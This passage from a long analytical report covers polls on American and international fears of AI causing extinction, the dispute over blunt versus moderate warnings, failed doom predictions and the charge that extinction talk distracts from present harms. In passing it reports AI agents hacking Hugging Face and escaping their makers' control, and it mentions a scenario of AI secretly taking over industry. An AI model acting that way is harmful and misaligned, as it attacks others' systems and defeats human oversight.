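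Counting only the stronger answers brings the results much closer together. In the Politico poll, 17 per cent thought it almost certain that AI would destroy humanity and 20 per cent saw a significant risk, which makes 37 per cent without the 26 per cent who said "moderate". In Quinnipiac's poll, 38 per cent were very concerned, and ABC's 33 per cent is slightly lower. It seems that somewhat more than a third of Americans take the danger very seriously, and that the size of the majority in a headline depends on how many milder answers the pollster includes.

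ABC also asked about extinction as one of several risks, and it ranked last. Most respondents saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems (73 per cent), eliminating many jobs (65), leaving people unable to make their own decisions without it (62) and increasing economic inequality (54). People who have just thought about hacking, which has already happened, may set a higher standard for calling extinction a high risk than they would if asked about extinction alone.

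A pollster can also build a condition into the question. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns on AI risk, found that half of Americans thought it very likely that advanced AI would cause significant harm to humanity "if developed without proper safeguards". Someone who expects the safeguards to work could agree without being worried.

Many people seem to answer these questions without having thought much about them. In the Yahoo poll, 63 per cent thought it likely that AI would become too advanced for humans to control. But Android Central (2025) reports that 61 per cent of the same sample thought it likely that AI would keep improving but "never surpass human intelligence". Because the two shares total 124 per cent, at least 24 per cent of respondents must have called both outcomes likely. Some of them probably agreed with whatever sounded plausible as they went down the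 list, although the two answers don't strictly contradict each other, since a system could escape control without being cleverer than people.

The same problem affects questions about policy. In the Politico poll, 48 per cent said that AI was good enough and that development should pause, while 31 per cent wanted it to continue. When Quinnipiac offered four options, 30 per cent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47 per cent chose slowing down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), which reports a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September, also found that Americans wanted to slow AI down but not stop it. A campaigner who quotes the 48 per cent as support for a halt is probably counting many people who would have preferred a slowdown if offered one.

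Americans' views are similar to those in other countries. Public First put the Politico questions to more than 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, Canada, France, Germany and Spain. According to the Ukrainian site Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026), 55 to 65 per cent in each country saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity, and 45 to 51 per cent favoured a pause.

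### Which danger people have in mind

Even if a majority fear that AI could end humanity, they have not necessarily accepted the misalignment argument. In a Quinnipiac poll, 52 per cent worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33 per cent about autonomous AI agents harming humanity. But CBS found that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people.

A campaign for an international halt would appeal most naturally to the 33 per cent. The 52 per cent who mainly fear misuse might come to support a halt too, but the campaign would first have to explain why keeping AI in responsible hands is not enough.

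People also don't need to fear catastrophe to want regulation. Engagious (2026), which tests political messages, found support for its six proposed policies whether or not respondents worried about catastrophic risks. In Quinnipiac's poll, 73 per cent were concerned about human survival, but 86 per cent wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development.

### Belief, priority and action

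Pollsters call an issue salient when people rank it among the country's main problems. Someone can believe that AI might destroy humanity without ranking it among them. Because a question that mentions extinction draws attention to it, pollsters measuring salience have to let people name the problems themselves or make them choose between AI and other issues.

SmarterArticles cites a Gallup survey from March 2026 as evidence that salience is low. In that survey, 61 per cent of Americans worried a great deal about health care, the top concern, and AI was not among the 16 subjects listed. Respondents could not choose a subject that Gallup had left out, so the list is better evidence of Gallup's priorities than of the public's. A 2023 YouGov poll that did include AI found that at least four other possible causes of human extinction concerned more Americans than AI did. This fits the objections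 to the extinction statement that Rethink Priorities collected in the same year.

AI has since become an election issue, partly because of opposition to data centres, the warehouses of computers that AI runs on. ABC found that 66 per cent of Americans opposed building new ones, and 72 per cent opposed one in their own community. The Pulse of NH's copy of the story calls data centres a key issue in the November 2026 midterm elections. Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* argues that opposition to data centres and fear of extinction are two separate sources of hostility to AI. If so, a candidate could win votes by promising to block a data centre without promising anything to voters worried about superintelligence.

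The gap between belief and action is easier to see in the size of campaigns. On 28 February 2026, PauseAI and Pull the Plug held what PauseAI called the largest AI safety protest yet. About 300 people marched through King's Cross in London, past the offices of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. The Future of Life Institute's letter calling for a pause has fewer than 32,000 signatures after more than three years. If one American adult in a thousand wrote to a legislator about extinction, their campaign would be far larger than either of these.

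SmarterArticles goes further and concludes that September's warnings raised belief but did not change behaviour. Its main evidence on behaviour is the London march, which took place more than six months before Coxon resigned and in a different country from the polls. It also notes that people who say AI may destroy humanity keep using chatbots, and that 85 per cent of chatbot users in the Yahoo poll found them at least somewhat helpful. But giving up a chatbot would do nothing to stop a superintelligence, so continuing to use one doesn't show that the fear is insincere.

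Low efficacy is a more likely reason for inaction. CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026) reports a May survey in which two-thirds of Americans thought government policy would certainly or probably fail to make sure AI was used appropriately. In ABC's poll, 49 per cent trusted neither party to handle AI, while 26 per cent trusted the Democrats more and 19 per cent the Republicans. Witte's model predicts that people who see a threat but doubt the remedy will take little action, and voters who trust neither party have no obvious way to vote on the issue.

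Opinion can still turn into action quickly when an event makes the danger concrete. A discussion in The Argument, an American magazine, compared AI with abortion. Polls before the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade* showed that doing so would be unpopular, but not how much it would hurt Republicans in the 2022 elections. One participant said he feared that only a crisis would make AI matter to voters in the same way.

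### The party divide

A Pew survey from June 2025, reproduced in prorevnews' *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (2026), found almost no difference between Republicans and Democrats in their concern about AI. Republicans had been more concerned for several years before that. An American study by Clearer Thinking from October 2025 also found that political alignment had no statistically significant effect on overall concern about AI.

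In March 2026 YouGov asked whether people feared that a technology, not necessarily AI, would end the human race. In September a YouGov poll for The Economist, reported in *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), asked how serious the risks of AI were.

| Poll | Answer | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, June 2025 | More concerned than excited about AI | 51% | 50% |
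| YouGov, March 2026 | Concerned that a technology will end the human race | 46% | 37% |
| Public First, September 2026 | At least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity | 70% (Harris voters) | 60% (Trump voters) |
| YouGov, September 2026 | Risks of AI are very serious | 53% | 29% |
| ABC News, October 2026 | High risk of extinction | 40% | 24% |

The questions differ, so the rows don't form a trend. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* offers a better comparison. Between 2023 and September 2026, the share of liberals concerned about AI causing the end of humanity rose from 42 to 61 per cent, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45 to 44 per cent.

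Trump's dismissals may have kept conservative concern from rising along with everyone else's, because people often take their opinions on unfamiliar subjects from politicians they trust. But the gap already existed in March, well before he called the fear a hoax, and liberals may also worry more about AI because Trump is the one regulating it. The messenger may also matter, since Engagious found that citing warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei persuaded liberals fairly well but did not persuade conservatives.

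The partisan division is still milder than on many subjects. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) breaks down the Politico results and shows that the same share of Trump and Harris voters, 17 per cent, thought AI was almost certain to destroy humanity. The parties were 16 points apart on extinction in ABC's poll but 30 points apart on whether AI would increase inequality. Most Republicans (54 per cent) said the government was doing too little to regulate AI, and slightly more Trump voters wanted a pause (44 per cent) than wanted development to continue (40 per cent). They differ from campaigners on the race with other countries. Irtafax reports that nearly half of Trump voters thought the United States should keep its lead in AI even if that meant taking risks.

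### How much the warnings changed

The difference between the 53 per cent of October 2025 and the 63 per cent of September 2026 doesn't show that Coxon and Hubinger changed public opinion, because YouGov asked how likely destruction was and Public First asked how large the risk was, with different answers to choose from. SmarterArticles makes roughly this comparison when it cites the Politico poll as proof that the week "did move the numbers". If the ABC poll had come out first in place of Yahoo's, the same reasoning would have shown a rise of 30 points.

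Polls that repeat a question are more useful, and they show little sudden change. The share of Americans who told Reuters/Ipsos that AI was having a negative effect on society rose from 36 per cent in August to 39 per cent in September. With samples of about 1,300, a three-point difference could easily be due to chance. In Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), published in March, 55 per cent expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, compared with 53 per cent at the end of September. Neither question mentions extinction, so the warnings may have changed beliefs about extinction without affecting people's general view of AI.

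The larger rise came before OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face and before Coxon resigned. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share of people expecting AI to do more harm than good rose from 44 per cent in April 2025 to 55 per cent in March 2026. Pew's figures also rose, from 37 per cent of Americans more concerned than excited in 2021 to 52 per cent in mid-2026. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), which reports the June survey, shows that worry about job losses was rising too. CBS found in May that most Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, as they had over the previous year. In September it found that people's views on AI were tied to their fears about jobs but not closely to their party.

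Fear of extinction has not risen steadily with the number of warnings. In 2023 YouGov asked 20,810 adults how concerned they were that AI might cause human extinction, and 19 per cent were very concerned and 27 per cent somewhat concerned. MarketingProfs reports that the combined share had fallen from 46 to 36 per cent by the end of 2024. If the famous letters of 2023 raised public concern, the effect had worn off or something else had outweighed it.

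Using AI products doesn't seem to reassure people much. In ABC's poll, half of Americans said AI was good for them personally, but 57 per cent said it was bad for society. Adults under 30, who report using it more than older people, were the most likely to say it was bad for society, at 65 per cent. They also have the most working years ahead of them, so worries about jobs may explain this better than their experience with chatbots.

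The warnings are the main reason that 69 per cent of respondents knew AI companies were calling for a slowdown, since there would have been no such news without them. It is less clear that the public believed the warnings because of who gave them. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, reads the Politico poll as showing that most of the public accepts AI leaders' claims. About half of its respondents thought the leaders were sincere, while 26 per cent thought the warnings were marketing. But in a Quinnipiac poll, 74 per cent of Americans said they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Many of them may already have shared the leaders' worries before hearing the warnings.

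The incidents of 2026 make it even harder to isolate the warnings' effect. Hacking topped the list of high risks in ABC's poll, three months after OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face. Coxon's posts reached people who had already heard about a real AI system getting out of its makers' control. The signatories of the 2023 letters could describe this only as a possibility.

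## Blunt or moderate: the dispute over tone and certainty

People who think AI could end humanity disagree about how to warn the public. Some want to state the danger as starkly as they see it, while others would add caveats or start with something less alarming. Climate scientists had much the same argument a generation earlier, and one of them, Stephen Schneider, called the problem the "double ethical bind".

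In the hot summer of 1988, American news programmes linked the drought to the greenhouse effect, mostly with pictures of ruined crops and very little science. Schneider (1988) described a "double ethical bind" in *The Greenhouse Effect and the U.S. Summer of 1988*. Scientists should tell the public their doubts and caveats, but most of them also want to prevent harm, and a 20-second television spot that reaches 50 million people is too short for caveats. He had no formula for the right balance. He also feared that a cold, wet summer in 1989 would reduce scientists' credibility.

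A year later Schneider put it more loosely to Discover magazine. He said scientists had to "offer up scary scenarios" and say little about their doubts, and each had to decide how to balance being effective with being honest, adding, "I hope that means being both." Critics quoted him for years without that last sentence, and the economist Julian Simon credited him with a remark about "stretching the truth" that he had never made. In his reply, Schneider (1996) complained that critics also left out his two remedies. The first was for scientists to find metaphors that convey both urgency and uncertainty, such as his own image of loaded dice, in which greenhouse gases replace some of the cold faces with warm ones and no single hot summer proves anything. The second was to back up their short statements with articles and books for anyone who wants the caveats.

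### The case for bluntness

MIRI doesn't accept that honesty and effectiveness conflict. Several people advised its communications manager to campaign for a worldwide halt more diplomatically, by keeping to ideas that politicians already consider respectable. In its communications strategy, MIRI (2024) gave three reasons for refusing:

- Many other organisations already take the diplomatic approach. Many of their staff agree with MIRI in private and give the public a "watered-down version".
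- Audiences are tired of political manoeuvring and know when someone is manipulating them.
- A worldwide halt is such a large demand that legislators will back it only if they understand that the alternative is everyone's death, including their children's.

MIRI accepts that it may lose invitations in the short term because of its bluntness. The argument about other organisations justifies having one blunt group, but it is not a reason for the diplomatic ones to change.

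Soares thinks they should change too. In MIRI's 2025 essay *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, he argues that speakers who seem ashamed of their concern teach listeners to treat it as shameful. He recalls a dinner with an elected official where he had urged the other guests to speak their minds. Their strongest warning was that AI might help Iranians make nuclear material. The official replied that superintelligence might wipe everyone out, and that this could start in as little as three years.

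Soares's main example is SB 1047, a California bill that, in his words, "more-or-less" required AI companies to file annual safety reports. He had advised its drafters to be much more explicit about extinction. The legislature passed a weakened version, which the governor vetoed. One of the drafters concluded that a slightly milder bill might have become law, but Soares blamed the bill's mildness. He argued that people who believed everyone was going to die would hardly ask for annual reports, so politicians assumed the bill was about something else, such as protecting large companies from new competitors.

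As evidence, he quotes Ted Cruz and J. D. Vance, who attacked AI regulation for helping China and entrenching the big firms. But neither could vote on the California bill, and the state's legislators passed it. Soares concedes that the episode fits his friend's view as well as his own.

Soares puts more weight on advance praise for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He and Yudkowsky approached about seven national security professionals, of whom five praised the book strongly and one gave a qualified statement. Soares also reports that most of the celebrities he wrote to without an introduction never answered, and that most elected officials and people working in AI declined to comment. The endorsements show that a blunt book need not put off prominent people who agree to read it, but not that it frees politicians to act, since the members of Congress who praised the book privately would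 not do so in public.

Blunt warnings do get attention. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think extinction warnings are sincere but mistaken. In *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?* (2026), they acknowledge that Coxon's resignation and his talk of extinction drew far more coverage than the hacks OpenAI's agents had actually carried out. But they question whether more urgent warnings lead to better policy.

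Soares's central claim, that listeners can tell when someone is holding back, remains untested. Johanna's participants found the fear article less credible than the hope article, but her articles differed in emotion, not in frankness. Researchers could test the claim directly by varying only the size of a speaker's request and asking people whether they thought he believed what he was saying.

### Leading with jobs and children

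Other campaigners would start with harms people already recognise. Messages about jobs and children did best in the test of 18 messages, and extinction did worst. Kasirzadeh (2025), in *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, adds that lawmakers can write rules against specific, observable failures without first deciding what they think about superintelligence, which may sound to them like science fiction. Security experts and engineers will also join a coalition more readily if it values the work they already do. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* makes a related case for a broader movement. It describes a protest in San Francisco in March 2026 that drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, mostly men.

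Kasirzadeh can honestly lead with concrete harms because she thinks they deserve the most attention. It is harder to defend a campaigner who worries mainly about extinction but talks about children because that subject tests better. Everything the campaigner says may be true, and all speakers have to choose what to mention, but people who are asked for help usually assume they have heard the main reason for the request.

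One way to judge such a campaign is to ask whether the harm it cites would justify the measure it proposes. A campaigner can honestly ask for limits on chatbots for teenagers if they think those limits worthwhile even if superintelligence never arrives, but it is dishonest to ask for a worldwide halt to AI development in the name of teenagers' mental health, because nobody would stop the whole field for that reason alone. It also matters what supporters would think if they learned the campaigners' other reasons. Trippenbach and colleagues are open about their concern with extinction, but a parent who sees only an advertisement based on their research won't know of it.

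Climate scientists have faced this version of the problem too. Some people argue that they play down the worst cases because hope motivates the public better than fear does. RealClimate, a blog by climate scientists, observed that this would put them in a "reverse double ethical bind", where the effective message is milder than the honest one. Schneider's second remedy also applies here. A campaign can reasonably lead with jobs if its website states the fear of extinction where an ordinary visitor will find it. If opponents have to dig for it, they can present the whole campaign as a front, and Soares's suspicion about softened messages will have been correct.

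### *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Yudkowsky and Soares took the blunt approach in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Little, Brown published on 16 September 2025. The title is a conditional claim that a superintelligence would kill everyone, whoever built it, and the text limits this to systems built with anything like today's methods and understanding. They do not predict that everyone will die, or give a date. MIRI's strategy even describes it as tragic if humanity never builds smarter-than-human systems. Readers who fully accept the title can still disagree about the danger, because they may disagree about whether anyone will build such a system. Someone who sees a 60 per cent chance of that has a p(doom) of 60 per cent, while someone who expects governments to ban it can feel fairly safe.

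In the title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, "anyone" is a reply to people who want the right country to build it first, and "if" implies MIRI's remedy of a worldwide halt. Yudkowsky and Soares might make an exception for narrow systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. But the "if" is easy to miss. The Times of London, for example, ran its favourable review under the headline "AI — it's going to kill us all".

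The second half of the title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is unhedged and expresses equal confidence in two claims. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence's goals are "vanishingly unlikely" to match human values, and that people would lose to it as surely as they lose to the chess program Stockfish, even if nobody can predict the moves. The chess comparison supports only the second claim. Whether there would be a conflict at all depends on the first, which is the one Thorstad and many other sceptics dispute.

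The journalist Jesse Singal calls the book a bestseller (Singal, in *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony*), and it appeared on the New York Times lists for hardcover nonfiction and for print and e-books combined. Its place on those lists is weaker evidence of public appeal than it might be, because Soares had urged sympathisers to pre-order so that the book would reach them. Authors often do this, but the lists don't show how many buyers were already convinced.

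Reviewers disagreed widely about the book. David Shariatmadari, the Guardian's nonfiction books editor, found it "as clear as its conclusions are hard to swallow" and thought anyone who cares about the future should read its arguments. Stephen Marche wrote in the New York Times that it reminded him of a Scientology manual, and that getting through it felt like being stuck with tiresome students on their first mushroom trip. Marche's comparisons are objections to the book's tone, and its argument about AI could still be right.

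Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry's claims, wrote in the Times Literary Supplement that the book was thoughtful and entertaining but deeply flawed. He considered the situation worrying, though much less so than Yudkowsky and Soares suggest. Adam Becker, writing in The Atlantic, called the book condescending and shallow, and said it fails to make a scientific case based on evidence. He did not doubt that Yudkowsky and Soares were sincere, but wrote that they "are just wrong."

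Clara Collier's criticism is more awkward for MIRI because she wrote it for Asterisk, a magazine from the effective altruism movement, where many people take existential risk from AI seriously. She found the book less coherent than its authors' earlier work, with examples that don't quite make sense and premises they never fully explain. She also accused them of not revising their beliefs.

A gentler book might have pleased Marche, but it would not have won over the reviewers who enjoyed this one and rejected its conclusion. Ian Leslie called it "a lot of fun" in the Observer but was not convinced. In New Scientist, Jacob Aron found it "extremely readable" and "fatally flawed". Collier's complaint about missing explanations is more about how the book presents its case. MIRI expected this problem, and its 2024 strategy included a detailed online reference for the complexity that a short popular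 book would have to omit, which is what Schneider recommended. But most readers will not look it up, and missing steps weaken a book more when its conclusion is more certain.

### Too casual or too careful

In November 2026 the blogger Alex Wennerberg complained in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* (Wennerberg, 2026) that AI safety researchers are bad at sounding as though they mean what they say. He doesn't judge whether their predictions are true, but takes them at their word and asks why so few other people do. He writes that Evan Hubinger announced his estimate of more than 10 per cent like "a fun little factoid". The columnist Tim Harford noticed the same tone, remarking on the "maniacally cheery exclamation mark" in *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026). Wennerberg thinks the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris made the opposite mistake by burying a forecast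 of disaster within a year under "dry qualifiers". Protesters who chain themselves to OpenAI's gates may seem slightly mad, but nobody doubts that they believe what they say.

Wennerberg and Soares both assume that audiences judge what speakers believe by how they behave. But a speaker can be frank and still get the tone wrong. Hubinger's statement was as frank as Soares could want, yet it struck Wennerberg as unserious. Soares says in a footnote that by cowardice he means the content of a message, not its tone, and he accepts that apparent arrogance can cause a backlash.

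The complaint is less fair to Shlegeris. He gave a "maybe 20%" chance that within a year misalignment would prevent people from living normally, because of death, enslavement or collateral damage such as a major war. Without the qualifiers, a reader might take this for a 20 per cent chance of extinction. Wennerberg comes close to this misreading when he describes how he would feel if he believed in a 10 to 50 per cent chance of extinction next year.

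A calm tone does not always suggest insincerity. Surgeons speak calmly about their patients' chances of dying, and patients generally believe them. But a surgeon usually has a treatment to offer, while Hubinger wrote that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence.

### Do forecasters of extinction know anything special?

Narayanan and Kapoor object to putting a number on extinction risk, whatever the tone. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in July 2024, they argue that forecasters of extinction have no special knowledge, evidence or models that make their hunches more credible than anyone else's. They reposted the essay in September 2026 as *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, because such numbers were now driving public debate.

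Estimates of extinction risk from AI rest on personal judgement, because there are no past cases to count and no adequate theory to extrapolate from. Astronomers can use thousands of small asteroid impacts to estimate the risk of large ones that nobody has observed, but no comparable theory exists for the technical progress and politics on which AI risk depends. People's judgements differ widely. In a months-long tournament in 2022, where participants tried to persuade one another, the median AI expert put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 per cent and the median expert forecaster put it at 0.38 per cent.

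Good track records don't settle who is right either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event, and another who is just as good but never goes below 1 per cent. They calculate that showing which was better would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another. The numbers are so large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, a few hundred thousand should be enough. In every 100,000 questions with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 100 per cent, about five of the events below 1 per cent would happen, while the cautious forecaster's figures would imply ten. But nobody makes a few hundred thousand forecasts, so track records still can't settle the question.

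An employee of the forecasting site Metaculus replied in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* that probabilities make people accountable, because others can check who forecasts AI progress accurately. That is true of AI progress, but Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that skill at forecasting benchmarks carries over to forecasting extinction. Harford describes a project that may narrow the gap between the two by using AI systems to forecast AI disasters of increasing size, starting with a loss of a billion pounds or a thousand lives. People can then check the forecasts of smaller disasters first. The systems put the chance of AI killing about a billion people by 2050 below 5 per cent.

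The claim that nobody has special knowledge of AI risk applies to optimists too. The philosopher Carissa Véliz, whose views appear in The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026), argues that predictions are "all over the place because we are clueless". Yet in the sentence before, she calls the lowest estimates probably the most accurate, and complete ignorance would give her no reason to prefer them. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that would do good even if the risk is negligible. Someone equally ignorant could ask for policies that would be sufficient if the risk is high, and a reporting rule might meet only the first standard.

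Their objection counts most against very confident estimates, such as LeCun's "well below 1 per cent" and MIRI's "over 90". It also applies to confident claims without a number, such as "Everyone Dies", which is more confident than almost any published p(doom).

### Predictions of doom that failed

Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* lists earlier technological catastrophes that the public came to expect: nuclear war, pollution and exhausted resources, overpopulation, and global warming. Civilisation is still here, and the article suggests that people's appetite for such predictions exceeds the number of real catastrophes. It adds that people should judge each prediction on its own reasoning.

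The record of failed warnings counts heavily against people who announce certain doom from AI, but counts little against those who put the risk at one in ten. If four dangers each had a 10 per cent chance of destroying civilisation, and were independent, there would be a 66 per cent chance (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9) that none of them did. Four failed warnings are therefore about what one would expect even if the 10 per cent estimates were right. If each danger had a 90 per cent chance, the probability of surviving all four would be one in 10,000. The record is also limited to failed warnings, because nobody would be left to record one that came true.

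The argument that fears of extinction from AI can be dismissed because they resemble old fears about overpopulation is hard to combine with Narayanan and Kapoor's. If nothing in the past resembles extinction from AI closely enough to support a forecast, the comparison with overpopulation is too weak to rule it out.

It is also hard to say which predictions failed. Nuclear war could still happen. After the First World War, many people feared that new weapons would destroy civilisation. Civilisation survived, but cities were bombed, as some had foreseen. Other dangers receded partly because people acted on the warnings, as when governments phased out the chemicals that were damaging the ozone layer. Simon used the failed-predictions argument against Schneider and offered to bet that measures of human welfare would improve. By Schneider's account, he and the biologist Paul Ehrlich named 15 environmental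 trends that they expected to get worse, but Simon declined to bet on them because he did not wager on physical conditions such as the ozone layer.

Two veteran critics of environmental alarm draw a more useful lesson in Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*. They claim no expertise in AI, but their experience has taught them to check each step on the way to the supposed catastrophe. A 2025 RAND study, for example, ruled out extinction by nuclear war because there are too few warheads, but concluded that AI might cause extinction by secretly producing potent greenhouse gases. They ask why an AI that could secretly take over that much industry couldn't build more warheads. This objection can be judged on its merits, regardless of how earlier predictions of catastrophe turned out.

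Sceptics have made bad predictions too. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander reminds the psychologist that he repeatedly doubted language models would become much more intelligent. In 2022 the two had been arguing about models that could not reliably add one trophy to two, which the next generation could do. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks AI will never surpass people, but it doesn't show that a system that did so would turn on them.

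In the online discussion of *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* (2024), one commenter thought Yudkowsky had no good record of predicting AI progress, and that it was a "cop-out" for him to claim that endpoints are easier to predict than the steps towards them. Another replied that scientists can predict the climate of 2100 but not the weather two months ahead. That is true, but climate scientists have well-tested physics and long records to work from, and nobody has anything similar for superintelligence.

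Speakers who give dates face the risk that worried Schneider in 1988. A forecast of 20 per cent isn't wrong just because the event doesn't happen, but few people who remember the warning will remember the percentage. Shlegeris's own estimate implies an 80 per cent chance that the event won't have happened by November 2027, and critics would then be able to add his forecast to their list.

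## The charges of distraction and self-interest

Campaigners can answer complaints about tone by changing how they speak, but two other complaints apply to warnings about extinction whatever the wording. According to the distraction hypothesis, such warnings draw concern away from the harm AI is already doing. The other complaint is that they serve the companies that build AI, either as advertising or by helping those companies get the laws they want.

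The journal *Nature* made both charges in an editorial of June 2023, a few weeks after the one-sentence statement on extinction. AI Now Institute's *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* reproduces the central passage. Nature's editors thought that the picture of AI as an all-powerful machine encourages investment, weakens the case for regulating the industry, and lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the debate. Amba Kak, who directs the AI Now Institute, told them that the industry's open letters were "essentially drawing boundaries around who counts as an expert in this conversation". The editors wanted consultations on AI rules to include researchers who study AI's harms and people from the communities most exposed to them. Marginal Revolution's *Nature on AGI risk* (2023) quotes this demand but complains that the editorial dismissed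 the larger risk without engaging with it.

Alex Hanna, of the Distributed AI Research Institute, and the linguist Emily Bender put the case more angrily in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. The real harms they list include wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and wage theft by software that manages workers. They accuse company laboratories of publishing pseudoscience that points regulators towards imaginary scenarios, and they call the voluntary commitments that AI companies made to President Biden in 2023 toothless. They consider extinction a fantasy, not just a lesser danger, because in their view language models understand nothing.

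Much of the disagreement is therefore about the size of the risk. If the danger is real, time spent on it is hardly a distraction, even if other concerns get less attention as a result, but if it is imaginary, that time is wasted regardless. Whether talk of extinction does displace other concerns, however, is a factual question with at least a partial answer.

### What a warning might displace

The critics have several kinds of displacement in mind, which need different evidence:

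- The public may worry less about present harms. Academic ethicists make this charge in University of Washington's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today*, and blame the reporters who invite such predictions as well as the technology leaders who supply them.
- Research money may go to work on superintelligence that would otherwise have paid for work on bias or surveillance.
- Lawmakers may spend the little time they have for AI on the wrong problem.

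Most critics assert that warnings about extinction from AI distract from other problems, but don't explain how. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues try to explain it in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*. They argue that governments pass only so many laws a year, funders have to choose, and people take cues from one another about what deserves attention, so a subject that becomes a global priority must take attention and resources from others. They compare extinction from AI to an asteroid strike, which could also end humanity but gets little money because it is so improbable. The comparison assumes that extinction from AI is also very improbable, which the people warning about it deny.

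The argument from limited attention is reasonable, but it leaves open which subjects lose attention. A newspaper that runs a story about extinction may drop one about algorithmic bias, but it may equally drop one about football, and a reader who gets interested in AI through the extinction story may go on to read about bias.

### Hoes and Gilardi's test of public concern

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim that the public is distracted. Their three experiments had 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They registered their hypotheses in advance, which stops researchers from choosing a hypothesis to fit the results.

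Participants in three groups each saw five news headlines with their opening lines. The first group read about existential risk from AI, the second about its immediate harms and the third about its benefits. A control group saw no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in topic but not in writing quality.

In the first experiment, participants rated how likely AI was to cause various outcomes or be capable of causing them. Hoes and Gilardi realised that this question mixed up how probable an outcome is with how bad it would be. In the second experiment, they asked separately about each outcome's likelihood within ten years and its impact if it happened. In the third, they asked all three questions. The table shows the effect of the existential headlines. Asterisks mark effects that remained statistically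 significant after adjusting for the number of tests.

| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential catastrophe (1–5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms (1–5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms (1–10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harms (1–10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Five of the six figures in the lower three rows are positive, and the only significant one is an increase, whereas distraction by existential headlines would have made them negative. The headlines did make people take catastrophe more seriously, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. On a ten-point version of the same question in Study 3, the rise was 0.31 and no longer significant after the adjustment.

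The exception is the fall of 0.42 in Study 2, which the distraction hypothesis predicts. Its p-value, the chance of getting a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, was close to zero before the adjustment and 0.051 after it. Researchers usually want a p-value below 0.05, so the result narrowly missed. The adjustment is reasonable, because Hoes and Gilardi tested 69 hypotheses, and about three would fall below 0.05 by chance even if headlines had no effect (69 × 0.05 = 3.45). Still, a result this close to the threshold would be hard to dismiss if it were the only one.

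The main reason to doubt the distracting effect is that the fall disappeared in Study 3, which had more participants and asked each of them to rate every statement instead of one picked at random. Study 3 had no British participants, though, so it does not rule out a small distracting effect in Britain. In Study 2 itself, the headlines lowered the average rating of impact but raised the average rating of likelihood, and neither change was significant after the adjustment.

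Hoes and Gilardi conclude that people are much more concerned about immediate harms than about existential ones, but the ratings they collected support a narrower claim. Respondents thought AI more capable of causing immediate harms and more likely to cause them. Most campaigners on extinction risk would agree, since misinformation and bias have already happened. Respondents rated the impact of the two kinds of harm about equally. Taken literally, that would make human extinction about as significant as misinformation, so perhaps they gave high marks to everything or pictured something well short of extinction.

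A rating scale also doesn't capture limits on people's time, since someone can give both dangers ten out of ten without having to choose which to spend an hour on. The control group saw no headlines, whereas in a real newspaper a story about extinction takes space from another story. As in the other experiments on AI warnings, participants answered straight away, so the results are weak evidence about the effects of several years of coverage.

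Google search data provide a rough check that doesn't rely on the survey. Searches for algorithmic bias and for the AI Now Institute were higher after the wave of extinction stories in spring 2023 than in the months before it. Copyright may be an exception. Searches for it grew over the whole period, but after allowing for interest in AI generally, they tended to be lower when interest in existential risk was high. These are only correlations, and they don't show what people would have searched for without the extinction stories.

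### Money and lawmakers' time

Experiments on headlines cannot show what foundations or legislatures do. The available evidence on these institutions comes mostly from 2023, when existential risk and present-day harms competed most openly, and little of it fits the charge of distraction.

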